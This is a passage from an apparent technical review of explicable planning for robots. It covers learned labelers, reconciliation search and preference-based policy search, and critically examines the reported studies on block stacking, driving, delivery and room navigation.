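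The modified planner, FF-EXPD, joins the steps it has chosen so far to a relaxed plan for the rest and runs the labeler on the result. It combines the predicted score and the estimated remaining cost into one value for each new state. If the best new state improves on the best value so far, the planner discards the alternatives and continues from that state. Otherwise it keeps all the new states and looks further ahead. This strategy, called enforced hill climbing, can be fast because it discards many partial plans, but it stops at the first plan that reaches the goal.

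The labeler gets less information about the relaxed part of a plan. A relaxed plan may be impossible in reality, so the planner describes its steps only by their actions, without the states. Relaxed plans can also omit return trips, such as the drive from square 1 back to square 4. In the nine-square example, the annotator found a return trip inexplicable. A plan may therefore seem more explicable early in the search than it turns out to be.

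Zhang and colleagues do not give the formula that combines the score with the cost. Zakershahrak and Zhang do give one for their disaster-site planner. If $r$ is the number of steps in the relaxed plan, $n$ is the number of steps in the partial plan and relaxed plan together, and $F$ is the predicted score, their heuristic is

$$h = (1-F)\cdot n \cdot r + r = r\,(1+m)$$

Here $m = (1-F)\,n$ is the number of steps that the labeler predicts people will find inexplicable. The planner adds $h$ to the cost so far and continues with the partial plan that has the lowest total. Suppose two partial plans each have a cost of 5 so far and ten relaxed steps left. If only the first contains a strange step, their totals are 25 and 15, so the planner continues with the second.

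The penalty shrinks as the robot gets closer to the goal. A strange step adds 10 to the total when ten steps remain, 1 when one step remains, and nothing once the plan is complete. The formula therefore steers the search away from strange steps early on, but unlike the original objective with its weight $\alpha$, it does not minimise a fixed combination of cost and distance.

### Why the first plan found may not be the best

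An explicability score can rise or fall as the planner adds steps, whereas a plan's cost never falls as long as no action has a negative cost. Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate this with the car that signals too late. If an observer objects only to the signal, the score is 1 after each of the three sideways moves and drops to 0.75 after the signal.

A search that always extends the partial plan with the highest score can therefore go wrong. Suppose the car has to end up in the left lane with its indicator on, and the gap beside it is about to close. It can change lanes at once and signal afterwards, or it can drop back, which looks odd to the observer, and then signal and change lanes behind the other car.

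| After step | Score if it moves at once | Score if it drops back first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 (finished) | 0.75 |
| 5 | | 0.8 (finished) |

The search follows the first plan to the end because the second one starts with a score of 0. If it stopped there, it would return a plan that scores 0.75 and miss the one that scores 0.8.

Kulkarni and colleagues deal with this by continuing to search after the first solution. Their method, reconciliation search, also extends the most promising partial plan first. It drops any partial plan that exceeds a cost limit and continues until it has found every loop-free plan within that limit or has no states left to explore. It then returns the plan with the highest predicted score. The method is "anytime", meaning that the robot can stop it early and use the best plan found so far. This may often be necessary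 because the number of plans grows quickly with their length, and two choices at each of 20 steps give more than a million.

The search in Sreedharan and colleagues' pseudocode is less thorough than this description. When it reaches a state it has already explored, it explores that state again only if the score there is higher than it was one step earlier. It could therefore skip the partial plan that would have led to the best result.

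The regression described earlier compares complete plans, but the search also has to score partial ones. Kulkarni and colleagues compare each partial plan with a plan in the human's model that leads to the same state. This can hide a detour for several moves. In the maze with glass floors, the robot leaves the expected route at its second move, but after four moves it is on a square that the observer would also need four moves to reach. If the search uses the shortest plan to that square, all three distances are still zero. The distances jump at the fifth move, when the robot reaches a square that the observer would have reached in three. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that the search could instead use the beginnings of the plans that the observer expects for the whole task. In the maze, this would reveal the detour at the second move.

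Reconciliation search uses a cost limit instead of the weight $\alpha$, which can lead to quite different choices. Suppose the limit is 30, and one plan costs 20 and scores 0.95 while another costs 30 and scores 0.96. Reconciliation search returns the second plan, even though it costs 50% more and scores only 0.01 higher. With the weighted objective, the robot would choose that plan only if $\alpha$ were above 1,000.

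A cost limit also does not make a plan safe. An observer who does not know that a floor is wet may expect the robot to drive straight across it. *Safe Explicable Planning* calls this kind of problem a critical issue that earlier work on explicable planning left unresolved.

### Why a planner's own score is weak evidence

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted score tends to choose one that the model overrates. Suppose people would score each of a robot's 20 candidate plans at 0.7, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of the 20 predictions will be about 0.89, but people would still score that plan at 0.7.

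New human labels do not have this problem, because people's judgments do not depend on the model's errors. If the planner has found plans that the model overrates, people will give those plans ordinary scores.

Kulkarni and colleagues separate the predicted scores, which they call "internal", from the scores people give. The internal scores rise as reconciliation search finds better plans for each problem, but they would rise in any search that keeps the best plan so far, even if the scores had nothing to do with what people think. Kulkarni and colleagues also asked people to score the final plans, which does test whether people find those plans expected.

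### The rover planning test

Zhang and colleagues compared FF-EXPD with the ordinary FF planner in six trials, each with 100 generated rover problems that had up to six hidden goals. When FF-EXPD used only the explicability score, its plans were significantly more explicable than FF's in every trial, and somewhat more predictable. When it used only the predictability score, its plans were significantly more explicable and significantly more predictable than FF's in every trial.

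They report plan lengths for the planner that used predictability. All the rover's actions have the same cost, so the number of steps in a plan also measures its cost.

| Trial | FF, average steps | FF-EXPD, average steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |
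| All | 23.1 | 24.6 | 6.5% |

Zhang and colleagues put the increase in plan length at about 10%, but only two of the six trials come close to that. The average increase is 1.5 steps, or 6.5%. They don't report plan lengths for the planner that used explicability, so its increase may have been larger or smaller.

The comparison covers only problems in which FF's plan had a predicted explicability score below 0.85, because Zhang and colleagues were interested in cases of low explicability. This is reasonable for showing that the method can repair strange plans, but it exaggerates how much the method would help overall. The test left out most cases in which FF's plan already makes sense and there is little to gain.

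The filter could also create an apparent gain. Some plans fall below 0.85 only because the model underrates them. FF-EXPD's plans were not filtered this way, so their predicted scores would tend to be higher even if the two planners were equally good. This would matter less if the comparison used scores from the rule that stood in for a human observer rather than from the model, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify which they used. Even with the rule's scores, the test would show only that the planner can satisfy the rule.

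### Stacking blocks with a real robot

Three studies asked people to judge the plans that an explicable planner had produced.

| Study | Test problems | People | People's scores for the explicable plans | Cost of the explicable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 8 | 13 | 0.98 on average, against 0.78 for cost-optimal plans | not reported |
| Simulated car | 13 | 10 | higher on all 13 problems | equal on 6 problems, higher on 7 |
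| Delivery robot | 8 | 9 | higher than for cost-optimal plans | higher on all 8 problems |

In the block-stacking study, the robot built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same to people, but the robot could tell them apart by markers. Heavy blocks took more effort to pick up, so the robot sometimes chose a plan with more steps to avoid lifting one. In one test problem, a heavy block stood on the left of the table, and the plan that took the least effort was to leave it there and put two light blocks on top. FF-EXPD moved the heavy block instead, which took more effort but looked more sensible to someone who did not know its weight.

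After training the labeler on towers of three blocks, Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight new problems with towers of three to five. For each problem, they filmed the robot carrying out one plan from FF-EXPD and one from a cost-optimal planner. The 13 participants, recruited on campus, each labeled all 16 plans from the videos.

Participants found 97.3% of the steps in FF-EXPD's plans explicable, compared with 77.8% for the cost-optimal plans. Even with a task label as broad as "building tower", they left more than a fifth of the steps in the cost-optimal plans unlabelled, so these steps must have looked quite pointless. They also rated how comprehensible each whole plan was, giving FF-EXPD's plans an average of 9.65 out of 10 and the cost-optimal plans 6.92. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

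This is much better evidence than the rover test, because people labelled the finished plans and the planner could not benefit from the model's errors. The difference is also large. But each person saw both plans for every problem, and seeing a tidy plan may have made the other one look worse.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the step labels agreed with the whole-plan ratings. They used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely different measures of the same thing agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.78 for FF-EXPD's plans and 0.67 for the cost-optimal plans. For two measures with the same spread and a correlation of $r$,

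$$\alpha_C = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

so these values correspond to correlations of about 0.64 and 0.50. The share of explicable steps would then account for about 41% of the variation in ratings for FF-EXPD's plans and 25% for the cost-optimal plans. This is a real connection, but much of what people thought about a plan did not show up in the step count. Some of the rest may be noise, and some may come from how serious each strange step seemed.

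The test problems were again unusual, because Zhang and colleagues created them only for cases in which a plan was likely to look strange. The cost-optimal plan was less explicable than another plan in only four of the 23 training problems. If the training problems are more typical of the robot's work, and the improvement of 19.5 percentage points applied only to problems like those four, the average improvement would be about 3.4 points.

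The study also does not show that the robot needed to learn from labels. The cost-optimal plans looked strange because the robot was avoiding blocks that people did not know were heavy. A planner that treated all blocks as equally heavy would probably have produced many of the same plans as FF-EXPD, without a labeler. Zhang and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

The researchers hoped that explicable plans would reduce distractions for people working near a robot. But the participants had no work of their own, so the study tested only whether the plans made sense to someone paying attention to them, not whether they reduced distraction.

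### The car and the delivery robot

Kulkarni and colleagues tested reconciliation search on 13 new problems for the simulated car. The search used the random forest trained on the drivers' earlier scores. Ten people then marked each action as explicable or not, both in the search's plans and in the car's cost-optimal plans. On all 13 problems, people gave the search's plans higher average scores than the cost-optimal plans.

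Kulkarni and colleagues do not report a significance test for this result. If the two kinds of plan were equally explicable and each problem were an independent coin toss, the chance that the predicted kind would win on all 13 would be about 1 in 8,000. The problems are not fully independent, because the same people judged them, but the result is still unlikely to be luck.

On six of the problems, the explicable plan was also optimal. The ordinary planner could have returned any of several optimal plans, and nothing in its method favoured the one that people would understand. In such cases, a robot can use the score just to break ties, which makes its behaviour more expected while keeping the plan optimal.

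On the other seven problems, the explicable plan cost more. Kulkarni and colleagues set a high cost limit so that the search would include the most explicable plans for every problem. The extra cost is therefore not the minimum needed for the car to make sense to people. A lower-cost plan with a slightly lower score might have satisfied them nearly as well.

Explicable plans always required more work from the delivery robot. In a typical problem, it had to bring an electronic device and a drink to someone's desk. The explicable plan delivered them separately rather than on one tray, so the robot had to make two trips. Nine people scored the plans for eight such problems from pictures of the robot at each stage, and gave the explicable plans higher scores.

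The problems were all similar to this one, so the result does not mean that explicable deliveries are generally less efficient. A robot delivering two parcels could presumably carry both at once without surprising anyone. People may also have marked down the shared tray because they disliked the risk of a spill, even if seeing a robot use one did not surprise them.

When a robot repeats a task many times, changing its surroundings may take less effort than having it follow an inefficient plan every time. Sreedharan and colleagues return to the robot waiter that can't pass between two tables. Barriers between the tables would show customers that the way is blocked, so they would expect the robot to go around. In a small demonstration, a search chose from the 64 combinations of six possible barrier locations. It chose no barriers if the robot had to serve a booth only once, and two if the robot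 served the customers at each of two booths up to ten times.

The calculation assumes that customers gradually get used to the robot, so each repetition of the same odd route counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Ten repetitions then count as

$$\frac{1-0.9^{10}}{1-0.9} \approx 6.5$$

first-time surprises. The demonstration used a written human's model and chosen weights, so it shows how the trade-off works but not how quickly real customers get used to a robot.

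### Searching a building together

In all of these tests, people only watched. Zakershahrak and Zhang extended the labelling method to a team in which the person's decisions are part of the plan, and they call the new measure interactive plan explicability.

The robot plans for both itself and its human teammate. It uses a rough model of the person to predict which location she will send it to next, and puts her predicted commands and its own moves into a single sequence. When it reaches one of her commands in the plan, it waits. If she gives the predicted command, the robot continues. Otherwise, it replans from the current situation. The planner keeps the steps already taken as context for the labeler, since a move that makes sense at the start of a search may look odd after several detours.

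The task was the disaster-site search described earlier. Each problem had four locations to visit, two to five obstacles that the person could see, and others that only the robot could detect. The researchers trained the labeler on 34 plan traces from 16 problems and tested the planner on four new problems.

| Test problem | Ordinary FF planner | Explicable planner | With a human |
|---|---|---|---|
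| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | not reported |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.714 | not reported |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.757 | not reported |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | not reported |
| All actions together | 0.672 | 0.820 | 0.811 |

The last column shows plans that people created by directing a robot that used an ordinary planner. Zakershahrak and Zhang expected these plans to be fairly explicable, because people can change their commands when the robot does something unexpected.

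In the text, they write that their planner's score is within 0.1% of the human plans' score and 13.9% away from FF's, but the differences in their table are 0.9 and 14.8 percentage points. The 13.9 is the difference between the human plans' score and FF's, so they may have copied the wrong figure.

The two planners tied on two of the four problems, so the whole improvement comes from the other two. Its size also depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall figures count every action equally, which gives long plans more weight. If each problem counts equally instead, the explicable planner averages 0.82 and FF averages 0.75, a difference about half as large.

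Zakershahrak and Zhang do not say who or what scored the test plans. The only human judgments they describe are in the training data, where people said whether each action made sense, and they present the learned model as the way to score a new plan. So the model probably scored both planners' plans. In that case, the explicable planner chose its plans using the same model that later scored them, and a higher score shows mainly that the search worked. The explicable planner even scored slightly higher than the teams with a real person, which could easily happen if it had found plans that the model overrates.

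Zakershahrak and Zhang conclude from the similar scores of 0.820 and 0.811 that their planner's plans are close to what people expect. But two plans can have the same share of explicable actions and be completely different. One robot might start with the nearest room and another with the farthest, and both could score 0.8. Comparing the actions in the two plans directly would have tested the claim better. The human commands, which count as explicable by default, also raise the scores.

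A stronger test would have people work with both planners and label the robot's actions during the task. Zakershahrak and Zhang left such experiments to future work, including tests of whether explicable plans reduce the person's mental load and how often the robot has to replan.

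## How is expectedness learned for continuous motion?

Step labels suit a plan because a plan already consists of separate actions. A reaching arm or a turning car moves continuously, so someone first has to decide where each step begins and ends, and that choice affects the score. Suppose people find a half-second swerve in a ten-second movement strange. If a researcher cuts the recording into 100 equal pieces, five get the empty label and the movement scores 0.95, but it scores 0.67 if she cuts it into an approach, a swerve and an arrival. Some movements also look strange only as a whole, such as a robot following a long, smooth curve around an empty room, which may puzzle people although any short piece of the curve looks like normal driving.

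A conditional random field would also have trouble with such data, because it relies on facts that recur across plans, and an arm's exact joint angles almost never repeat.

The path also leaves out things that people care about, such as whether the robot is carrying a cup or a knife. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that different task plans can produce exactly the same motions, and that people may interpret those plans very differently. An older project, *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014), provides some evidence about knives. The researchers collected people's labels for videos of a robot moving a knife near a person, and learned from the labels that people want the knife to point away from them and stay far from their faces. The position of the robot's hand alone cannot show which way the blade points.

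### The case for straight lines

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that expectedness should be easier to learn for motion than for task planning, because people already expect a robot to move in a straight line where it can, and researchers can easily measure how far a path departs from that line.

This argument works best for an arm reaching across a clear table. In a furnished room, the shortest path can be the wrong one. When Jain and colleagues had a robot with no learned preferences cross a room, it took the shortest path and blocked the view of someone watching television.

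Knowing what people expect of a robot may not be enough to choose its path. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) describes a drone that people expect to fly straight to its destination. A heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about makes this impossible, but the drone can fly in a wide curve or zigzag along the straight line. The curve is more efficient because it has fewer sharp turns, but Gong and Zhang think the zigzag would look more expected because it stays closer to the line. Someone else might find the sharp turns stranger than the curve, so the only way to find out which path looks more expected is to ask people.

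### Comparing two clips

Gong and Zhang show people two short clips of a robot's behaviour and ask which is more expected. Nobody has to divide the motion into steps, name tasks or use a rating scale. But each answer does not show how much more expected one clip was, or which moment led to the choice.

A program turns the answers into a surrogate reward, a learned function $u$ that gives a number for each action $a$ in each state $s$. For continuous motion, a state might be the positions and speeds of all the cars on a road. The total for a clip $\sigma$ is the sum over its moments, $U(\sigma) = \sum_t u(s_t, a_t)$. A logistic choice model then gives the probability that a person calls the first clip more expected:

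$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{U(\sigma_1)}}{e^{U(\sigma_1)} + e^{U(\sigma_2)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the neural network $u$ to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. To save effort, the program is meant to show people the pairs for which its predictions are least certain.

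### One function for two unknowns

An observer expects the robot to choose certain actions and has beliefs about what those actions will do. Researchers call the first a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the second the dynamics. Gong and Zhang show that the robot does not need to learn the two separately, which would take a great deal of data.

Let $\pi^H$ be the policy the observer expects and $T^H$ the dynamics she believes in. In her model, the probability of a whole movement $\tau$ is the probability of its starting state, $\rho(s_0)$, times the probability of each action and each result:

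$$p^H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi^H(a_t \mid s_t)\; T^H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the surrogate reward for each moment is

$$u = \log \pi^H(a_t \mid s_t) + \log T^H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

then the total for a movement is the logarithm of its probability, apart from the starting state. More expected movements get higher totals, and the choice model compares their probabilities.

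As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car is following another car that suddenly slows down. An observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the following car will brake and a 20% chance that it will steer into the next lane. She also believes that braking has a 90% chance of slowing the car and that steering has a 95% chance of getting it into the other lane.

| Clip | Action expected | Result expected | Product | Logarithm |
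|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brakes and slows down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| B: steers and changes lane | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| C: brakes and slides | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −2.53 |

When she compares A with B, the model gives a probability of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.19), or 79%, that she picks A. With enough answers like hers, training would make the reward for A about 1.33 higher than for B. The robot could then rank braking as more expected without identifying whether this comes from her beliefs about drivers or about brakes.

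Clip C shows a gap between the theory and the program. The car takes the same action in the same state as in clip A, and only the result differs. But Gong and Zhang give their neural network only the state and the action as inputs, so it assigns the same reward to the moment of braking in both clips. The slide can affect the rewards only at later moments, when the car is too close to the one in front.

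Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Rewards of −0.33 and −1.66 predict the same answers as rewards of 0.67 and −0.66, because the difference is the same. Gong and Zhang prove that only one function matches the observer's expectations for movements of every length, but these comparisons cannot identify it. This matters when the robot chooses how long to take. If the learned rewards were 1 too high at every step, a 15-step route would gain five points too many relative to a ten-step route. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the exact function would mean optimising over all pairs of movements, which is not feasible. They normalise the rewards instead, which sets a convenient scale but does not recover the constant.

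### What the robot maximises

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. Gong and Zhang add the surrogate reward to the task reward $r$, which the robot's designers write:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r + \lambda\,(u + H_T + H_\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ in task planning. $\gamma$, which is usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The entropies $H_T$ and $H_\pi$ measure how unpredictable the results of the robot's actions are and how unpredictable its choices are, respectively.

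The entropies appear because Gong and Zhang define explicability for a policy rather than a single movement. A policy is perfectly explicable if it produces each movement exactly as often as the observer expects. Their score is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise, with no lower limit, whereas the plan scores lie between 0 and 1.

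For example, an observer might think a drone is equally likely to pass a tree on the left or the right. Either way, the surrogate reward is $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. If the drone chooses at random, the entropy of its choice adds 0.69 and the score is 0. If it always goes left, the entropy is zero and the score stays at −0.69. Someone who watches a single flight could not tell which of these the drone is doing. In the plan-distance method, both routes would count as expected plans and have a distance of zero.

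The entropy term rewards the robot for going where outcomes are more random, but a lower surrogate reward cancels this out when the observer knows about the randomness. If an icy patch sends the robot left or right with equal probability and she knows this, the average surrogate reward is −0.69, the entropy is 0.69 and the total is 0. If she is instead 90% sure that it will slide left, the total is −0.51, so the robot has a reason to avoid the patch.

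### Four simulated worlds

Gong and Zhang first tested the method in four small simulated worlds. A robot starts in the upper left corner of a seven-by-seven area and has to reach a goal worth 100 points. It loses 100 points for falling into a pit and one point for each step. A program with mistaken beliefs about the robot answered the comparisons in place of a human observer.

In worlds 1 and 2, the simulated observer believes the robot is more likely to fall into the pit when it is near the pit, but the robot's movements are equally reliable everywhere. In worlds 3 and 4, the robot can take an icy road or a sandy one. The observer expects it to slip on ice and cope well with sand. The robot actually handles ice well, but it easily gets stuck on sand in world 3 and crosses sand slowly in world 4.

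The robot trained with Explicable Policy Search detoured around the pit in the first two worlds. It took the icy road in world 3, where following the observer's expectation would have been disastrous, and the sandy road in world 4, where following that expectation did little harm. When Gong and Zhang removed the observer's mistakes, the robot went back to the most efficient routes.

They compared it with three other robots. The first learned only from the task reward, using a standard method called soft actor-critic. The second learned only from the comparisons. The third used policy shaping, which learns one policy from the reward and another from the comparisons, then multiplies their probabilities. In each cell below, the first number is the average task return (the total reward in a run) and the second is the reported explicability score.

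| World | Explicable Policy Search | Task reward only | Comparisons only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
| 2 | 94.1 / 92.1 | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 95.6 / 90.7 |
| 3 | 96.8 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | −178.8 / −181.5 |
| 4 | 92.4 / 92.2 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 90.1 / 90.1 |

Policy shaping failed in world 3 because the two policies it combines disagreed. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying the probabilities makes both actions equally likely. Adding rewards avoids this because a large loss on the task can outweigh a small gain in expectedness.

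Gong and Zhang report that their method had the highest explicability score in all four worlds. However, the second numbers can't be that score as they define it, because it is never positive. The numbers are equal to the task return or slightly below it, so they may be the return minus the divergence. If so, the divergence was 0.2 to 2.1 for Explicable Policy Search and 2.5 to 4.9 for the robot that used only the task reward. This would also mean that the surrogate reward brought the robot closer to the observer's expectations in every world. The robot that learned only from comparisons would be closer still in worlds 3 and 4, with a divergence of 0.03, which makes sense because it had no other aim.

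The observer in the test also fit the method's assumptions, since her beliefs stayed fixed whatever she saw and her answers came from a model of the kind the method is meant to recover. Gong and Zhang also chose $\lambda$ by hand for each world, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences in behaviour. Raising $\lambda$ moved the robot from the efficient route towards the expected one. Choosing $\lambda$ would be harder for a designer who had no map of the observer's expectations.

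### The driving study

Gong and Zhang tested the method with people using a simulated motorway. A self-driving car follows another car at the same speed until the car in front suddenly slows down. The self-driving car can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing.

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips, and excluded one who failed a check involving a collision. Participants also rated the importance of four aspects of driving on a scale from 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front had the highest average rating, 4.57, and speed relative to neighbouring cars had the lowest, 3.28. Gong and Zhang used these ratings as weights in the task reward, so the task reward also depended on human judgments.

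They then trained three cars, showed a new group how the cars behaved on a sleety day, and received 11 valid responses. Each person rated all three cars from 1 to 10.

| Car learned from | Behaviour | Average rating | Standard deviation | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and comparisons | brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Task reward only | changes lane at once | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
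| Comparisons only | brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

The car trained with Explicable Policy Search got the highest rating, and its task return was about 8% below the best. The car that learned only from comparisons came dangerously close to the car in front because most trainers mistakenly believed braking would work well in sleet.

Gong and Zhang found a significant difference among the three cars' ratings using a one-way analysis of variance (p = 0.037). This test assumes that the 33 ratings are independent, but 11 people gave three each. The right test would compare ratings from the same person. Its result could be stronger if generous people rated all three cars highly, or weaker if they did not. The analysis also doesn't show which cars differ. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, again assuming independence, gives p of about 0.02 for the best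 car against the one that changes lane immediately, and about 0.10 against the one that only brakes. So there is only weak evidence that adding the task reward improved on comparisons alone.

A bigger problem is that the ratings may have measured preference rather than expectedness. Gong and Zhang report that raters found their car "the most preferable", and people can prefer behaviour that they did not expect. The ratings suggest that this happened. The trainers generally favoured braking over steering, so the car that only brakes should have matched their expectations best. Yet raters gave it 1.7 points less than the car that brakes and then gets out of the way. The raters may have disliked seeing a near collision.

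The training data have the same weakness, so the surrogate reward may have captured a mixture of what people expected and what they liked. According to the main paper, participants were asked which behaviour was more expected, but according to the appendix, they were asked to select their "preferred behavior" from each pair. The abstract of an earlier version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, also calls the resulting behaviours "more desirable".

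*RENEW* (2026), a method for correcting a robot's learned model of physics, also uses pairwise comparisons and the same kind of choice model, but people judge which movement is more realistic. The question they are asked can greatly affect which movement they choose. If a faulty model lets a robot pass through the walls of a maze, someone asked which run she prefers may choose the one through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner, while someone asked which is more realistic will reject it. A researcher could train all three kinds of model from the same clips by changing only the question.

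Gong and Zhang also infer that the raters overestimated the brakes, because they gave a low rating to the car that changes lanes at once. That car did best on the task reward, which was based on what people had said was important. But four importance ratings may be a poor summary of what people want from a driver. Passengers could know the road is slippery and still dislike a sudden lane change.

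### Adding limits on risk and inefficiency

With a weighted sum of rewards, a robot can make up for doing its task badly by behaving more as people expect. If $\lambda$ is 2, for example, a change that loses ten points of task reward but gains six points of surrogate reward still looks worthwhile. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, replace the sum with limits. Their robot maximises the surrogate reward among the policies that are safe and efficient enough:

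$$\max_\pi J_u(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge d_0, \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$$

Each $J$ is the average total over a run, with $J_u$ for the surrogate reward, $J_r$ for the task reward and $J_{C_i}$ for one kind of safety cost. A designer now has to choose the limits instead of $\lambda$. The limits are easier to interpret because "no more than this much time in the danger zone" has a meaning outside the formula.

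The method also leaves out the entropies. The drone that could pass a tree on either side would get −0.69 whether it always went left or chose at random. This removes the odd pressure on the robot to vary its route, but it also penalizes the robot for randomness that the observer already expects.

Hanni and colleagues collected no human judgments. They assumed the robot already had the surrogate reward and wrote the expectations for each test themselves. Their results therefore show what a planner can do with a surrogate reward, but add no evidence that researchers can learn one from people.

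In the first simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The imaginary user did not know about the hazards but expected the robot to avoid some boxes, which she thought were fragile. The robot that followed only the task reward pushed a box aside. The robot that followed only the user's expectations went through the hazards, as did one that used a weighted sum of the reward and the expectations. The robot that used the new method avoided both the boxes and the hazards. This comparison is a little unfair, because the other robots' objectives did not include the hazards.

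The second simulation was a better test, since all three versions had the same safety limit. The user expected the robot to press two buttons before going to the goal, while avoiding moving obstacles. The robot pressed both buttons without the efficiency limit, but only the nearer one with it, because the detour to the other would have exceeded the limit.

Hanni and colleagues also had a real robot arm help set a table. The user expected a cup near his place, but a glass stood in the way. The arm's most efficient plan put the cup somewhere else, and following the expectation alone would have tipped over the glass. With the limits, the arm gently pushed the glass aside and then put the cup where the user expected it. Another version picked up the glass and moved it first, which took longer. They did not ask people whether pushing the glass seemed as natural as lifting it.

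Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that the safety limit applies only to the average cost across runs. In the button simulation they set it at 2.5, which a robot could meet with no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 25 in the tenth. The limits can also be so strict that no policy meets all of them. Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing the efficiency limit then, but have no general rule for how far.

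### New motions and new rooms

Explicable Policy Search can produce routes through a familiar world that people never saw during training, such as the detours around the pit. Gong and Zhang show a single learned surrogate reward for Worlds 3 and 4, where the observers have the same beliefs, so the same judgments seem to have been used for two robots with different abilities. This makes sense because the expectations are the observer's and don't change if only the robot does. But a reward that depends on locations in one world would not help in a world with a different layout.

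PlanIt and a later project, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, tested new layouts directly. Neither learned exactly what people expect.

| Method | What it learned | Source of the judgments | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable Policy Search | which behaviour is more expected, or preferred | simulated observers; 14 people for driving | routes within the same world |
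| Safe Explicable Policy Search | nothing about people; it starts from a given surrogate reward | the researchers' assumptions | not tested |
| SLOT-V | which goal a motion seems to aim at | hand-written formulas | object positions and numbers |
| PlanIt | which paths disturb people | labels from internet users | rooms, including a different kind of room |

SLOT-V learns how legible a robot arm's motion is. For each object the arm might be reaching for, a neural network gives every point on the path a value, and the program adds up these values. If the totals for a blue and a red cube are 2 and 0.5, the model gives the blue cube an 82% probability of being the target. Adding a green cube with a total of 1 lowers this to 63%. The program can therefore handle any number of objects without new training. It also measures every position relative to the object, so the training remains useful when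 an object is moved.

Wallkötter and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 simulated paths over tables with two, three, five or six cubes. For new paths over the same tables, its accuracy was between 91% and 100%, depending on which of four formulas produced the labels. Its accuracy was at least 87% when the cubes were in new positions and at least 89% when there were four or eight cubes.

This is strong evidence that the model can apply a learned rule to new layouts, but the rule came from formulas rather than people, so even a perfect copy would repeat the formulas' errors. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022), the same three researchers had 640 people watch parts of a robot arm's movement and guess which of three objects it would pick up, then compared the guesses with ten formulas, including these four. The correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size, and some were negative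 because the formulas penalised longer movements. In a second test with 102 people, the viewing angle, which most of the formulas ignore, affected how well people guessed.

Training on people's guesses would require many participants. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, and the study of people's guesses used about 80 participants for each full movement. At that rate, 10,000 movements would take 800,000 participants, although fewer guesses per movement might be enough. Wallkötter and colleagues also tested T-REX, which learns from pairs of movements, much as Explicable Policy Search does. It reached between 75% and 88% accuracy on the test sets but needed about ten times as much data as SLOT-V, which suggests that pairwise comparisons, though convenient, require more data.

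PlanIt used people's judgments of robot motion. Jain and colleagues put 2,500 videos on a website, showing a robot moving through 122 simulated bedrooms and living rooms. Most were under 15 seconds. Users marked parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. They chose where each part began and ended, so no researcher had to divide the motion into steps.

Users did not explain why a part was bad, so the program had to infer what the robot had disturbed. Suppose the robot is near one person watching television and another sitting at a desk, and the program's current cost for that position is 0.6 for watching and 0.2 for sitting. If both activities are equally likely to draw complaints, the program attributes 75% of the bad label to watching and 25% to sitting. It then adjusts the cost of each activity and repeats the process. The model learns only 30 numbers, which describe things like how close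 to someone a robot can pass and from which direction.

Jain and colleagues tested how often the model ranked two paths in the opposite order from users' labels:

| Method | Errors in bedrooms | Errors in living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random costs | 52% | 48% |
| Keep far from objects | 46% | 42% |
| Count interruptions, using hand-written rules | 30% | 23% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same kind of room | 32% | 19% |
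| PlanIt, trained on the other kind of room | 27% | 17% |

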